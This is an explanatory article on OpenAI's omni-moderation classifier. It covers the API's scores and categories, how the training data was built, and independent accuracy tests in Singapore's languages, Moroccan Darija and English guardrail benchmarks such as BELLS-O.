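# OpenAI's omni-moderation model: text and image classification in the Moderation API

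## What the model takes in, what it returns and how it was built

Omni-moderation is a classifier, a model that sorts what it receives into categories instead of writing a reply. OpenAI offers it through the Moderation API, a web service that other companies' software can call. A developer who runs a chatbot or a comment section sends a message or a picture, and the service returns an estimate of whether it contains violence, hate, sexual material or other harmful content. The developer decides what to do with the result. In its guide to the service, *Moderation*, OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer or intervening with the accounts that submit it.

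The service launched in 2022 and at first took only text. According to the launch post, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, it was free for content generated with OpenAI's own API and did not yet support other traffic. OpenAI released omni-moderation on 26 September 2024 and built it on GPT-4o, its general-purpose model for text and images, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The new classifier accepts images in six categories and adds two text-only categories: illicit, which covers advice on wrongdoing, and illicit/violent, which covers advice on wrongdoing that involves violence. OpenAI also reported better accuracy outside English and scores that track real probabilities more closely. The service remained free, within rate limits.

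Most code calls the model as omni-moderation-latest, a name that points to the current dated version. More than two years after the release, that is still the first one, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. The model's page in the developer documentation, OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, lists no other dated version, and neither did the API reference, OpenAI's *Moderations*, on 1 December 2026. So tests from late 2024 and from 2026 should concern the same model, as far as OpenAI's documentation shows. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for the earlier text-only model, text-moderation-007, and omni-moderation as its replacement. The remaining GPT-4o versions leave the API on 14 January 2027, but omni-moderation was not on OpenAI's list of coming shutdowns as of November 2026.

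### One request, worked through

A request names the model and supplies the input, which can be text, an image or both together. The image can be a web link or a file encoded in the request itself, up to 20 MB. OpenAI's guide prints the full response for one such input, a single frame from a war film. Some of its lines look like this, with the scores rounded:

| Category | Category score | Category flag | Input the score applies to |
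|---|---|---|---|
| violence | 0.860 | yes | image |
| violence/graphic | 0.377 | no | image |
| self-harm | 0.001 | no | image |
| sexual | 0.0000002 | no | image |
| harassment/threatening | 0.002 | no | (empty) |
| hate | 0.0000003 | no | (empty) |

A category score is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses the model's confidence that the input contains that kind of content. The war-film frame has a fairly high score for violence and a low one for graphic violence. Each category also has a flag, which turns its score into a "yes" or a "no". OpenAI's *Moderations* defines the overall flag as "yes" if any of the thirteen category flags is "yes", so the frame is flagged because of a single category.

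That result is correct by the category's definition, which covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. It doesn't mean a film site should take the picture down. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. It also says a chatbot's polite refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing the user asked for.

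The guide does not give the score at which the API flags a category, and the cut-off is not always 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posted a result in which the API flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. In the war-film response, violence/graphic is not flagged at 0.377. If both results come from the same version, the two categories have different cut-offs, and the one for violence is lower. The evidence is only one user's post and one documentation example, but it is enough to show that developers can't reconstruct the flags from the scores with one rule. Developers who want a stricter or looser policy have to set their own thresholds on the scores. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on the scores may then need recalibration.

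The last column of the table comes from a field called category_applied_input_types, which lists the kinds of input that each score applies to. The model does not assess images for harassment or hate, so for an image sent alone those lists are empty. According to the guide, the scores for such categories are then 0. The developer's forum result does have exact zeros there, but the war-film example has tiny positive numbers, including 0.002 for threatening harassment. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. In either case, the score carries no information about the image. Software that stores only the scores will record a 0 for hate for a photograph of a racist banner and for a harmless one, so it is safer to check whether the list is empty.

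Since 4 June 2026, developers have had a second way to get the same scores. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for that day, they can add a moderation setting to an ordinary text-generation request and receive results for both the user's input and the model's output. The text model still generates its answer as usual, so the developer's software has to check the results before showing the answer. If the software streams the answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole output has been generated, too late to stop the first sentences from being shown. If moderation fails, the response can contain an error in place of the scores, which code that doesn't check for errors could treat as a clean result.

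### The thirteen categories

| Category | What it covers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | Text |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | Text |
| hate | Hate based on race, religion, gender or another protected trait | Text |
| hate/threatening | The same, with violence or serious harm to the group | Text |
| illicit | Advice on how to commit illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift" | Text |
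| illicit/violent | The same, with violence or the procurement of a weapon | Text |
| self-harm | Promotion or depiction of suicide, cutting or eating disorders | Text, images |
| self-harm/intent | A speaker's statement of doing or intending self-harm | Text, images |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it | Text, images |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promotion of sexual services | Text, images |
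| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | Text |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or physical injury | Text, images |
| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | Text, images |

Some category boundaries are not obvious from the names. Abuse of a group that shares no protected trait, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment. The sexual category excludes sex education and wellness, but the published wording of the violence category has no similar exception for films or news.

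Some categories cover only text, which leaves large gaps. If a developer sends a meme's picture and caption together, the hate score applies only to the caption, so a slur printed inside the picture doesn't affect it. The sexual/minors category is also limited to text, and OpenAI has a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, open to approved organisations. Omni-moderation does not accept audio or video, so a company has to transcribe voice messages and send video clips as still frames, which can lose what made the clip harmful.

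### The accuracy measures

Every test of a classifier like this one comes down to counting two kinds of error, harmful items that it misses and harmless items that it flags. Take an invented example. A forum has 1,000 posts, of which 50 are harmful. The threshold is the score above which the forum treats a post as harmful, and the forum tries two of them:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
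| Posts flagged | 60 | 33 |
| Harmful posts among them | 40 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 30 of 50 = 60% |
| Precision | 40 of 60 = 67% | 30 of 33 = 91% |
| False-positive rate | 20 of 950 = 2.1% | 3 of 950 = 0.3% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The detection rate, which researchers also call recall, is the share of harmful posts that the classifier catches. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags by mistake. F1 combines the first two into one number, their harmonic mean:

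F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the number of posts the forum wrongly flags from 20 to 3, but increases the number of harmful posts it misses from 10 to 20. The forum's users would notice a big difference, but F1 is almost the same at both thresholds, so the forum can't use it to choose between them.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The tester plots precision against recall at every possible threshold and measures the area under the curve. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of harmful items in the test set, which would be 0.05 for this forum. An AUPRC of 0.6 can be impressive on a test set with few harmful items but poor on one where half of them are harmful, so figures from different test sets can't be compared directly.

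Precision also depends on how common harm is, and harm is often very rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on the original classifier, reported that only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled included self-harm. A classifier with the error rates in the middle column of the table, screening a million such prompts, would catch 320 of the 400 that involve self-harm and wrongly flag about 21,000 others, for a precision of 1.5%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would hide this, since even a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.96% of the time.

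### How OpenAI makes the training data

That rarity shapes how OpenAI collects its examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2 June 2026) describes a repeating loop that combines real-world data stripped of identifying details, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples. It refers readers to the 2022 paper for details, but that paper describes the earlier, text-only model. According to OpenAI, the general method carries over to omni-moderation, but the specific numbers may not.

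Active learning means using the current model to choose which examples people should label next. Markov and colleagues began each round by drawing a large random sample of production data, the text that customers sent through OpenAI's services. They masked personal information and scored every item with the latest classifier. They then chose items to label, picking some at random so that the set would reflect ordinary traffic, some with high scores because these were likely to be harmful, and the rest with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain and would learn most from a human label. A final reweighting step made the selection more varied.

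The team compared active learning with random sampling. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 new items from 500,000. About 40% of the items chosen by active learning had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The proportional gain was largest for the rarest kinds of harm. Threatening hate made up 0.67% of the items chosen by active learning, compared with 0.03% under random sampling. In a round of 2,000 items, that is about thirteen examples instead of fewer than one.

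Annotators then label the items the system selects, and they disagree. Markov and colleagues met with their annotators regularly to discuss borderline cases and rewrote the instructions as they went. They audited the labels using F1 rather than plain accuracy, for the reason above. For each category, they checked 10 items that annotators had marked as harmful and 10 that the model scored above 0.5, treating the auditor's verdict as the truth. They also split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. Where the model and the label disagreed, they treated the label as suspect. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of suspect items were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the suspect items.

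Synthetic examples fill the remaining gaps in the training data. Almost no public data existed for self-harm, so the team had GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator at the time, write posts from templates that varied the narrator, the setting and the writing level. But the classifier got worse when the researchers generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had real ones and used the prompts in place of human labels.

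One use of synthetic data in the paper was to reduce counterfactual bias, where a model's classification changes because of the group a text mentions. Earlier versions of the classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a demographic group, which made a hateful sentence, or an object such as a black blanket, which made a harmless one. The team meant these examples to teach the model that neither the group's name nor the insult is hateful alone. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

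OpenAI repeats this result in its 2026 document, correctly attributing it to an earlier model. The result appears under "Fairness and Bias", but it is weaker evidence of fairness than that heading implies. AUPRC on hateful content measures how well the model finds hate, and a model can improve at that while still treating some groups worse than others. The paper acknowledges that the problem persisted, since the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score. Most of the improvement came later, when the team added 60,000 labelled production samples and AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.551 to 0.843. For graphic violence, the synthetic data lowered AUPRC from 0.165 to 0.093, and the production data then raised it to 0.443. Carefully labelled real traffic seems to have mattered most, and outsiders have no access to it.

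OpenAI has published little about the model itself. The 2022 paper describes an earlier, text-only classifier as a lightweight GPT-type network with eight small output modules, one for each of its categories at the time. For omni-moderation, OpenAI says only that the model is based on GPT-4o. Neither the release post nor the 2026 document gives the model's size or architecture, the number of training examples, the mix of languages in them or the way annotators labelled images. In 2022, only about 5% of the training samples were in a language other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not yet rigorously tested the classifier on non-English text.

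## OpenAI's accuracy figures and outside tests in other languages

OpenAI's main accuracy claim for omni-moderation was about languages other than English. For the 2024 release, OpenAI compared the model with text-moderation-007 on an internal test in 40 languages. The new model scored 42% higher overall and did better in 98% of the languages, which must mean 39 of the 40. The gain was 70% in languages with little training text, such as Khmer and Swati. The biggest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old score), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

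### What the 40-language test measured

The scores are weighted AUPRCs, which measure how well each model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones and can't go above 1. A large multiple is therefore possible only if the old score was low. The new Telugu score is 6.4 times the old one, so the old one must have been below 0.16. The same arithmetic puts the old model below 0.18 in Bengali and below 0.22 in Marathi. If the old Telugu score was 0.08, the new one would be 0.51, a real improvement that could still leave many harmful texts ranked below harmless ones. If the old model scored 0.75 in English, no successor could beat it by more than a third. The multiples are therefore evidence that text-moderation-007 barely worked in some languages, but they don't establish that omni-moderation now works well in them.

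OpenAI also reported that the new model scores higher in each of ten languages than the old model did in English: English, Spanish, German, Italian, Polish, Vietnamese, Portuguese, French, Chinese and Indonesian. The comparison is with the old model, so the new one may still be less accurate in Polish than in English. Telugu, Bengali and Marathi are not on the list, so even after their large gains they presumably remain below the old English level. The comparison also assumes that the test was equally hard in every language and had a similar share of harmful texts, since AUPRC depends on that share.

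Outsiders can't check either assumption. The release post has a chart comparing the two models, but OpenAI did not release the test texts. It also didn't say how many there were in each language, how many were harmful, or whether they were written by native speakers or translated from English. The 42% is ambiguous too. If it is the average of 40 separate percentage gains, Telugu, Bengali and Marathi account for 34 of the 42 points, and the other languages gained less than 9% on average. If it is the rise in the average score, those three languages matter much less. The second reading fits better with a 70% gain in low-resource languages. The comparison can no longer be repeated, because OpenAI scheduled the old model's shutdown for October 2025.

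One outside comparison dates from when both models were running. *Benchmarking the new moderation model from OpenAI*, an undated blog post by Portkey, which sells software for connecting to AI models, includes a test on 1,000 texts in several languages that it doesn't name. The detection rate rose from 9.8% with the old model to 25.4% with omni-moderation, and F1 rose from 0.167 to 0.322. These figures imply that precision fell from roughly 0.56 to 0.44. The two models disagreed on 80 texts, 75 of which only the new model flagged as harmful. Portkey, like OpenAI, found a large relative improvement, but omni-moderation still missed about three quarters of the harmful texts.

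### The scores by category

In June 2026 OpenAI published AUPRC figures for each category. The figures come from tests run at the 2024 release and cover text only, so OpenAI still has not published an accuracy figure for images.

| Harm | AUPRC, main category | AUPRC, narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | minors 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | graphic 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | intent 0.826, instructions 0.673 |
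| Harassment | 0.832 | threatening 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | threatening 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | violent 0.725 |

Every narrower category scores lower than the main one. Narrower categories usually have fewer harmful examples, and that alone lowers AUPRC, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the model is bad at recognising threats. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmful examples each category had.

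It is also unclear which texts the table is based on. The document refers to OpenAI's public test set and several other public datasets, but doesn't link the figures to any one of them. The public set can't be the only source, at least with its original labels, because they cover only eight kinds of harm and don't include illicit advice. The document has no breakdown by language, so the figures don't show how well the model works in Telugu or Tamil.

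### Singapore: LionGuard 2 and RabakBench

The most detailed outside evidence on languages comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) compare their small classifier for Singapore's languages with commercial services, including "OpenAI Moderation". They don't name the version they used, but the category mapping in their appendix includes OpenAI's illicit and illicit/violent categories, which only omni-moderation has.

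LionGuard 2 relies on another OpenAI product, the embedding model text-embedding-3-large, which turns each message into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small network uses these numbers to produce a safe-or-unsafe score and a score for each of six harms. GovTech trained only this network, on 26,207 texts, most of them comments from Singaporean forums. Three language models labelled the texts, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed. Training takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

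The main test set is RabakBench, which Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lost in Localization*. It has 1,341 texts in Singlish, the Singaporean English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects, and a Chinese, a Malay and a Tamil version of each. Both papers count a text as flagged if any relevant category score is above 0.5. The F1 scores are out of 100:

| Language | OpenAI, in Tan and colleagues | OpenAI, in Chua and colleagues | LionGuard 2 |
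|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 64.0 | 66.0 | 88.1 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 68.2 | 87.8 |
| Malay | 66.1 | 63.2 | 78.4 |
| Tamil | 7.4 | 6.9 | 66.6 |

The main results table in Tan and colleagues almost certainly has the Chinese and Malay labels swapped, since its figures for the two languages contradict both an earlier table in the same paper and the results in Chua and colleagues.

RabakBench is unusual in that 76.6% of its texts are harmful. A program that flagged every text would have a precision of 76.6%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 86.7. LionGuard 2 scores slightly higher than that in Singlish and Chinese, and lower in Malay and Tamil. The F1 scores on this test therefore depend mostly on how many harmful texts a system catches, and little on how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. For OpenAI's model, an F1 of 64.0 in Singlish corresponds to catching about half of the harmful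 texts. Its F1 of 7.4 in Tamil corresponds to catching about 4%, or some 40 texts out of more than 1,000.

There are good reasons to discount the Singlish result. Chua and colleagues produced 293 of the texts by searching automatically for mistakes made by five moderation systems, including OpenAI's. Their definition of harm is also broader than OpenAI's. It covers frank talk about how condoms work, as unsuitable for minors, while OpenAI's sexual category excludes sex education. It also covers legal but unkind behaviour such as spreading rumours, for which OpenAI has no matching category. LionGuard 2 had an advantage too, because the same team built the classifier and the benchmark and used the same three language models to label the training data and the benchmark. When Tan and colleagues added random typing errors to the Singlish texts, the F1 of OpenAI's model fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while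 LionGuard 2's fell by only 1.5 points.

Harm definitions and labels can't explain the fall from 64.0 to 7.4 in Tamil, because they are the same in all four versions. Translation might explain it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, translated the Singlish texts, and each translation kept the label of its original. If a threat became harmless in Tamil, failing to flag it would still count as a miss. After machine-translated Tamil made their own classifier worse, Tan and colleagues suspected that language models lose some of the toxicity when they translate.

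OpenAI's model also did badly on text originally written in Tamil. GovTech asked native speakers to write 391 difficult test cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Of the 108 Tamil cases, 36 were harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would have got 36 right. OpenAI's model got 39 right, LionGuard 2 got 44, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety got 72. On two other Singaporean test sets, of hateful and toxic text, OpenAI's model had F1 scores of 3.8 and 1.3 in Tamil, compared with 89.6 and 77.3 in Singlish. At a threshold of 0.5, omni-moderation seems to miss nearly all harmful Tamil of these kinds.

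### Moroccan Darija

Assoudi (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, tested omni-moderation-latest on online comments in Darija, the Arabic dialect that most Moroccans speak. The test set had 638 comments, about half of them toxic, and the results cover 630. This test used the API's own overall flag as the verdict instead of a threshold of 0.5.

OpenAI's model had an average precision of 0.688 and an average recall of 0.652 across the toxic and harmless comments. Recall averaged this way equals accuracy, so the model was right about 65% of the time on a test where a coin toss would be right half the time. It caught about 47% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Roughly three quarters of its flags were correct. One comment it missed calls someone, roughly, "neither a man nor a woman", and asks God to curse whoever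 raised him. The insult is obvious to a Moroccan reader but contains no swear word.

Assoudi founded Typica.ai, whose competing classifier came first with an accuracy of 83%. The company had also added its own labels to the dataset to cover the indirect insults and sarcasm that general-purpose systems tend to miss. According to the model card for the version it later released, Assoudi's *DarijaToxicityDetector* (2026), the classifier was trained on 9,568 comments from the same dataset. The test's design therefore partly explains the gap of 18 percentage points. OpenAI's own error rates are harder to dismiss, especially since the French company Mistral's moderation service had almost identical results.

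The model card also reports a repeat of the test in July 2026 with the same 630 comments. The accuracy of omni-moderation-latest fell to 63.0%, with 14 fewer correct verdicts than before. OpenAI's documentation lists only one version of the model, so the score should not have changed. The cause could be an undocumented change to the model or its cut-offs, a difference in how Typica.ai ran the test, or randomness in the service. A difference of 14 verdicts is too small to show which, but it is a reason not to treat the fixed version name as proof that nothing has changed.

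### Do the results conflict?

OpenAI's figures and the outside results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI measured improvement over an older model, while the outside tests of Tamil and Darija measured how much harmful content the new one catches. Both can be right, as the Portkey figures illustrate. The results also agree on some languages. Of the four languages on RabakBench, the model does best in Chinese, which is on OpenAI's list of ten. It also does fairly well there in Malay, which is closely related to Indonesian, another of the ten.

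A harder question is what has gone wrong in Tamil. AUPRC depends only on the order in which a model ranks texts, while the F1 scores in the Singapore tests depend on which texts score above 0.5. A model can rank Tamil texts well and still give all of them low scores. Here are two invented models, each scoring three harmful and three harmless messages:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the harmful messages | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.05, 0.03 |
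| Scores of the harmless messages | 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.01 |
| Harmful messages caught at 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.1 | Catches 3, no false alarms | Catches 1, two false alarms |

At a threshold of 0.5, both models look equally useless. Model A only needs a lower threshold for Tamil, which a developer could easily set, but Model B barely separates harmful texts from harmless ones at any threshold. The published Tamil results are compatible with either model. They also don't show how many more texts the API's own flags would have caught, since at least one of the API's thresholds seems to be lower than 0.5.

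The Darija results point more clearly to poor ranking. The model missed more than half of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about one in six of the harmless ones. If its scores were simply too low in that dialect, it would rarely flag harmless comments. A lower threshold would catch more toxic comments but also flag more harmless ones. Some of these apparent errors may reflect differences between OpenAI's and Typica.ai's standards for what counts as toxic.

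Poor ranking in Arabic would not be unusual for a moderation system. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, using harmful sentences paired with harmless ones that look similar. They measured ranking before setting any threshold, to separate it from how high or low a language's scores run overall. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two kinds of sentence less well than a single native speaker did. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Omni-moderation was not among the five, but the method would be well suited to testing it. Two of the three authors work for a vendor, Tuteliq.

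For Tamil, the raw category scores on RabakBench would largely show whether the model can tell harmful texts from harmless ones. All four versions have the same texts and the same share of harmful ones, so their AUPRCs can be compared directly, which is rarely possible across languages. A Tamil AUPRC close to the Singlish one would mean that the scores are merely too low, and a developer could choose a better threshold on half of the texts and check it on the other half. An AUPRC near 0.77, the level of random guessing on this set, would mean that the model can't separate harmful Tamil texts from harmless ones. The test should include texts that native speakers wrote in Tamil, to rule out translation errors, with labels that follow OpenAI's category definitions. An equivalent test for Darija would use the same comments in the dialect and in standard Arabic. It would keep the Latin letters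 and punctuation that Typica.ai removed, because Moroccans often mix scripts online. RabakBench is public and the API is free, so anyone could run the Tamil part with about 2,700 requests, half of them for the Singlish texts.

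## Independent benchmarks on chatbot requests, hate speech and images

The tests in Tamil and Darija used short texts of the kind people post online. Many developers instead use omni-moderation as a guardrail model, to screen users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the most detailed independent test of this use. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers and tested 24 of those systems on harmful requests. None of the three authors sells a guardrail, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant.

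### How BELLS-O works

The input test has 1,400 prompts, almost all in English, with 100 for each of eleven kinds of harm and 300 harmless ones. For most kinds of harm, the team wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from existing safety datasets and had an uncensored language model generate the other 30. Two authors approved every prompt.

The output test has 1,300 prompt-response pairs. An uncensored model wrote the responses, and the team told it to make its responses to the harmful prompts as harmful as possible. The test has no hate speech pairs because most of the hate speech prompts are statements, and a reply to them adds little new harm. One author checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs.

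In the first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, which looked suspicious because another Mistral model had generated some of them. After the team had a different model paraphrase the generated prompts, the small model's score fell to 94% and no other system's score changed much.

The team tested omni-moderation-latest five times on both sets. Here it is next to three other guardrail models:

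| System | Harmful inputs detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful outputs detected | Harmless outputs flagged | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (Alibaba) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| omni-moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 |

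Omni-moderation ranked 18th of 24 systems on inputs and 22nd of 23 on outputs. It also flagged more harmless inputs than any other system except Lakera Guard, so caution in flagging doesn't explain its low detection rate. It flagged only seven of 300 harmless prompts (2.3%), though.

Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its 94.9% detection rate comes from a strict mode that counts "controversial" as harmful. Its loose mode would detect 82.3% of the inputs, still more than omni-moderation. The strict mode added no false positives on this test, but the test has no borderline prompts, which a strict mode is most likely to flag wrongly.

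Omni-moderation is free, but the alternatives cost little. Waibl and colleagues put the cost of running Qwen3Guard on a rented graphics processor at 13 cents per 1,000 inputs, or less than half a cent if the processor handles many at once. Developers have to run Qwen3Guard themselves, whereas OpenAI runs omni-moderation for them. The times in the table are only a rough guide because those for omni-moderation include sending data over the internet and those for Qwen3Guard don't.

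The input detection rate barely changed across the five repetitions, and a single run about six months earlier gave almost the same figure, 74.0%. So the small drop in accuracy on Darija comments does not seem to be part of a general decline, at least not in English.

### Which harms it misses

Most of the difference between omni-moderation and the best system comes from a few kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm in BELLS-O | Omni-moderation, inputs | Omni-moderation, outputs | Qwen3Guard, inputs |
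|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Harm to minors | 95% | 79% | 99% |
| Cyber offences | 90% | 75% | 99% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 87% | 84% | 91% |
| Other illegal activities | 84% | 76% | 98% |
| Hate speech | 76% | (not tested) | 85% |
| Sexual content | 68% | 64% | 100% |
| Academic and professional dishonesty | 47% | 40% | 88% |
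| Privacy violations | 46% | 72% | 93% |
| Manipulation | 38% | 32% | 93% |

The API has no dedicated category for privacy, dishonesty or manipulation. One privacy prompt asks how to read someone's browsing history in secret, and one dishonesty prompt asks how to steal a colleague's ideas. The manipulation prompts include scams, which the illicit category should cover. They also include ways to make a partner feel worthless, which are cruel but often legal, and a model trained on OpenAI's thirteen categories probably wouldn't learn to flag those. These three kinds of harm account for 62% of the gap between omni-moderation and Qwen3Guard on inputs.

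The other 38% of the gap comes from eight harms that OpenAI's categories cover at least in part. Omni-moderation detected 85% of the prompts for these harms, and Qwen3Guard detected 96%. The largest shortfall is in sexual content, where omni-moderation missed 32 of 100 prompts and Qwen3Guard missed none. Differing definitions may explain part of that shortfall. For example, one of the benchmark's prompts is a question about how to avoid being recognised at an orgy, which OpenAI's narrower definition probably leaves out and many chatbot operators would allow.

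A service's overall score depends strongly on the categories it covers. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In a single run, it detected at least 90% of the prompts about hate, sexual content and self-harm, but only 7% of those about cyber offences. Its overall detection rate was 52.9%, well below omni-moderation's. Azure might still be better for a company that mainly worries about sexual content, since it detected 93% of those prompts.

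Excluding hate speech, which the response test leaves out, omni-moderation detected 73.9% of the harmful requests but only 69.9% of the matching responses. Llama Guard 4 did about twelve points better on responses than on requests, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model used as a judge, went from 64.6% to 92.1%. Harmful responses are often easier to recognise than the requests behind them because they spell out the harm. Omni-moderation benefited from this only on privacy, where its detection rate rose from 46% to 72%, perhaps because the responses describe spyware and other illegal methods.

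Omni-moderation's detection rate also varied with the source of the prompts. It detected 80.6% of the generated prompts, 76.8% of those from existing datasets and 62.0% of those the team wrote. The team wrote no prompts about harm to minors, one of the model's best categories, but that explains only about two percentage points of the gap. Most systems did worse on the hand-written prompts, though Qwen3Guard still detected 91.0% of them. One of the existing datasets is the public test set from OpenAI's 2022 paper, which might have helped omni-moderation a little. If real users write more like the team than like a language model, the 74.1% figure is too high.

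All of these prompts make their request openly. The team did not score omni-moderation on detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, so the figures don't apply to them.

### What the rates mean for a real chatbot

In the input test, 79% of the prompts are harmful. On most chatbots the share is far lower, and so is the precision. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, and omni-moderation has the same error rates on them as it had on the benchmark's inputs:

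| Share of messages that are harmful | Caught | Missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74 | 26 | 2,298 | 3% |
| 1% | 741 | 259 | 2,277 | 25% |
| 10% | 7,410 | 2,590 | 2,070 | 78% |

If 1% of the messages are harmful, only about a quarter of the flags are right, so a company that blocked every flagged message would block about three harmless messages for each harmful one. If it sent the flagged messages to human reviewers instead, they would have about 3,000 to read and would never see the 259 harmful messages that the model didn't flag.

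The false-positive rate is the least certain number in this calculation because it rests on only seven wrongly flagged prompts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 4.7%, so if 1% of messages are harmful, precision could be anywhere from 14% to 40%. The systems that flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-positive rate of 1.3%. At that rate, Qwen3Guard would wrongly flag about 1,290 of the 99,000 harmless messages, and more than half of its flags would be wrong.

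Real traffic is probably harder to classify than the benchmark's prompts. Waibl and colleagues kept only clearly harmful or clearly harmless prompts, which excludes ambiguous ones such as a novelist asking about poisons or a nurse asking about overdoses. They expect such prompts to raise false-positive rates but didn't measure this. The benchmark also gives each kind of harm equal weight, so detection rates will differ for products with a different mix. A chatbot might see a rate close to 95% if its harmful requests are mostly about violence, but less than half that if they are mostly about manipulation. The benchmark reports only yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't show how much a different threshold would help.

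### Real traffic and misleading words

A second comparison from 2026 includes some of what BELLS-O leaves out. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a company that tests AI models ran omni-moderation and other guardrails on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

- WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts) combines generated and human-written requests.
- ToxicChat (5,083 prompts) consists of messages that real users sent to a public chatbot, of which about 7% are toxic.
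- XSTest (450 prompts) has 250 safe prompts with alarming words in them, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 unsafe ones.

ToxicChat is much closer to real traffic than a set where most prompts are harmful, and XSTest checks whether a classifier reacts to words instead of meaning. The company measured F1, recall and specificity, and publishes the scores as interactive charts. Specificity is the share of safe prompts that a system lets through, or 100% minus the false-positive rate. For omni-moderation, the specificity scores on ToxicChat and XSTest are the most useful, because they show the false-positive rate on harder prompts than the 300 harmless ones in BELLS-O.

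The headline score averages the three F1 scores and is harder to interpret, because a program that flagged everything would get about 0.13 on ToxicChat but 0.62 on XSTest. The speed comparison also puts omni-moderation at a disadvantage, because Artificial Analysis timed it over the internet but timed the other models on the machines that ran them.

NVIDIA was a partner in the project, and the comparison includes several of its guardrail models. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. Artificial Analysis also wrote safety policies for the models that accept one, while omni-moderation used its built-in categories. This fairly reflects how developers use omni-moderation, but it gave some competitors instructions closer to what the test measures.

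### Hate speech: an audit of the older model

Neither comparison shows how omni-moderation handles difficult cases of hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) studied such cases before omni-moderation's release. Between March and August 2024, the audit sent five million queries to five commercial services, including OpenAI's, whose model it lists as text-moderation-001. Its OpenAI results therefore apply to an earlier model, but they show which errors to look for in omni-moderation.

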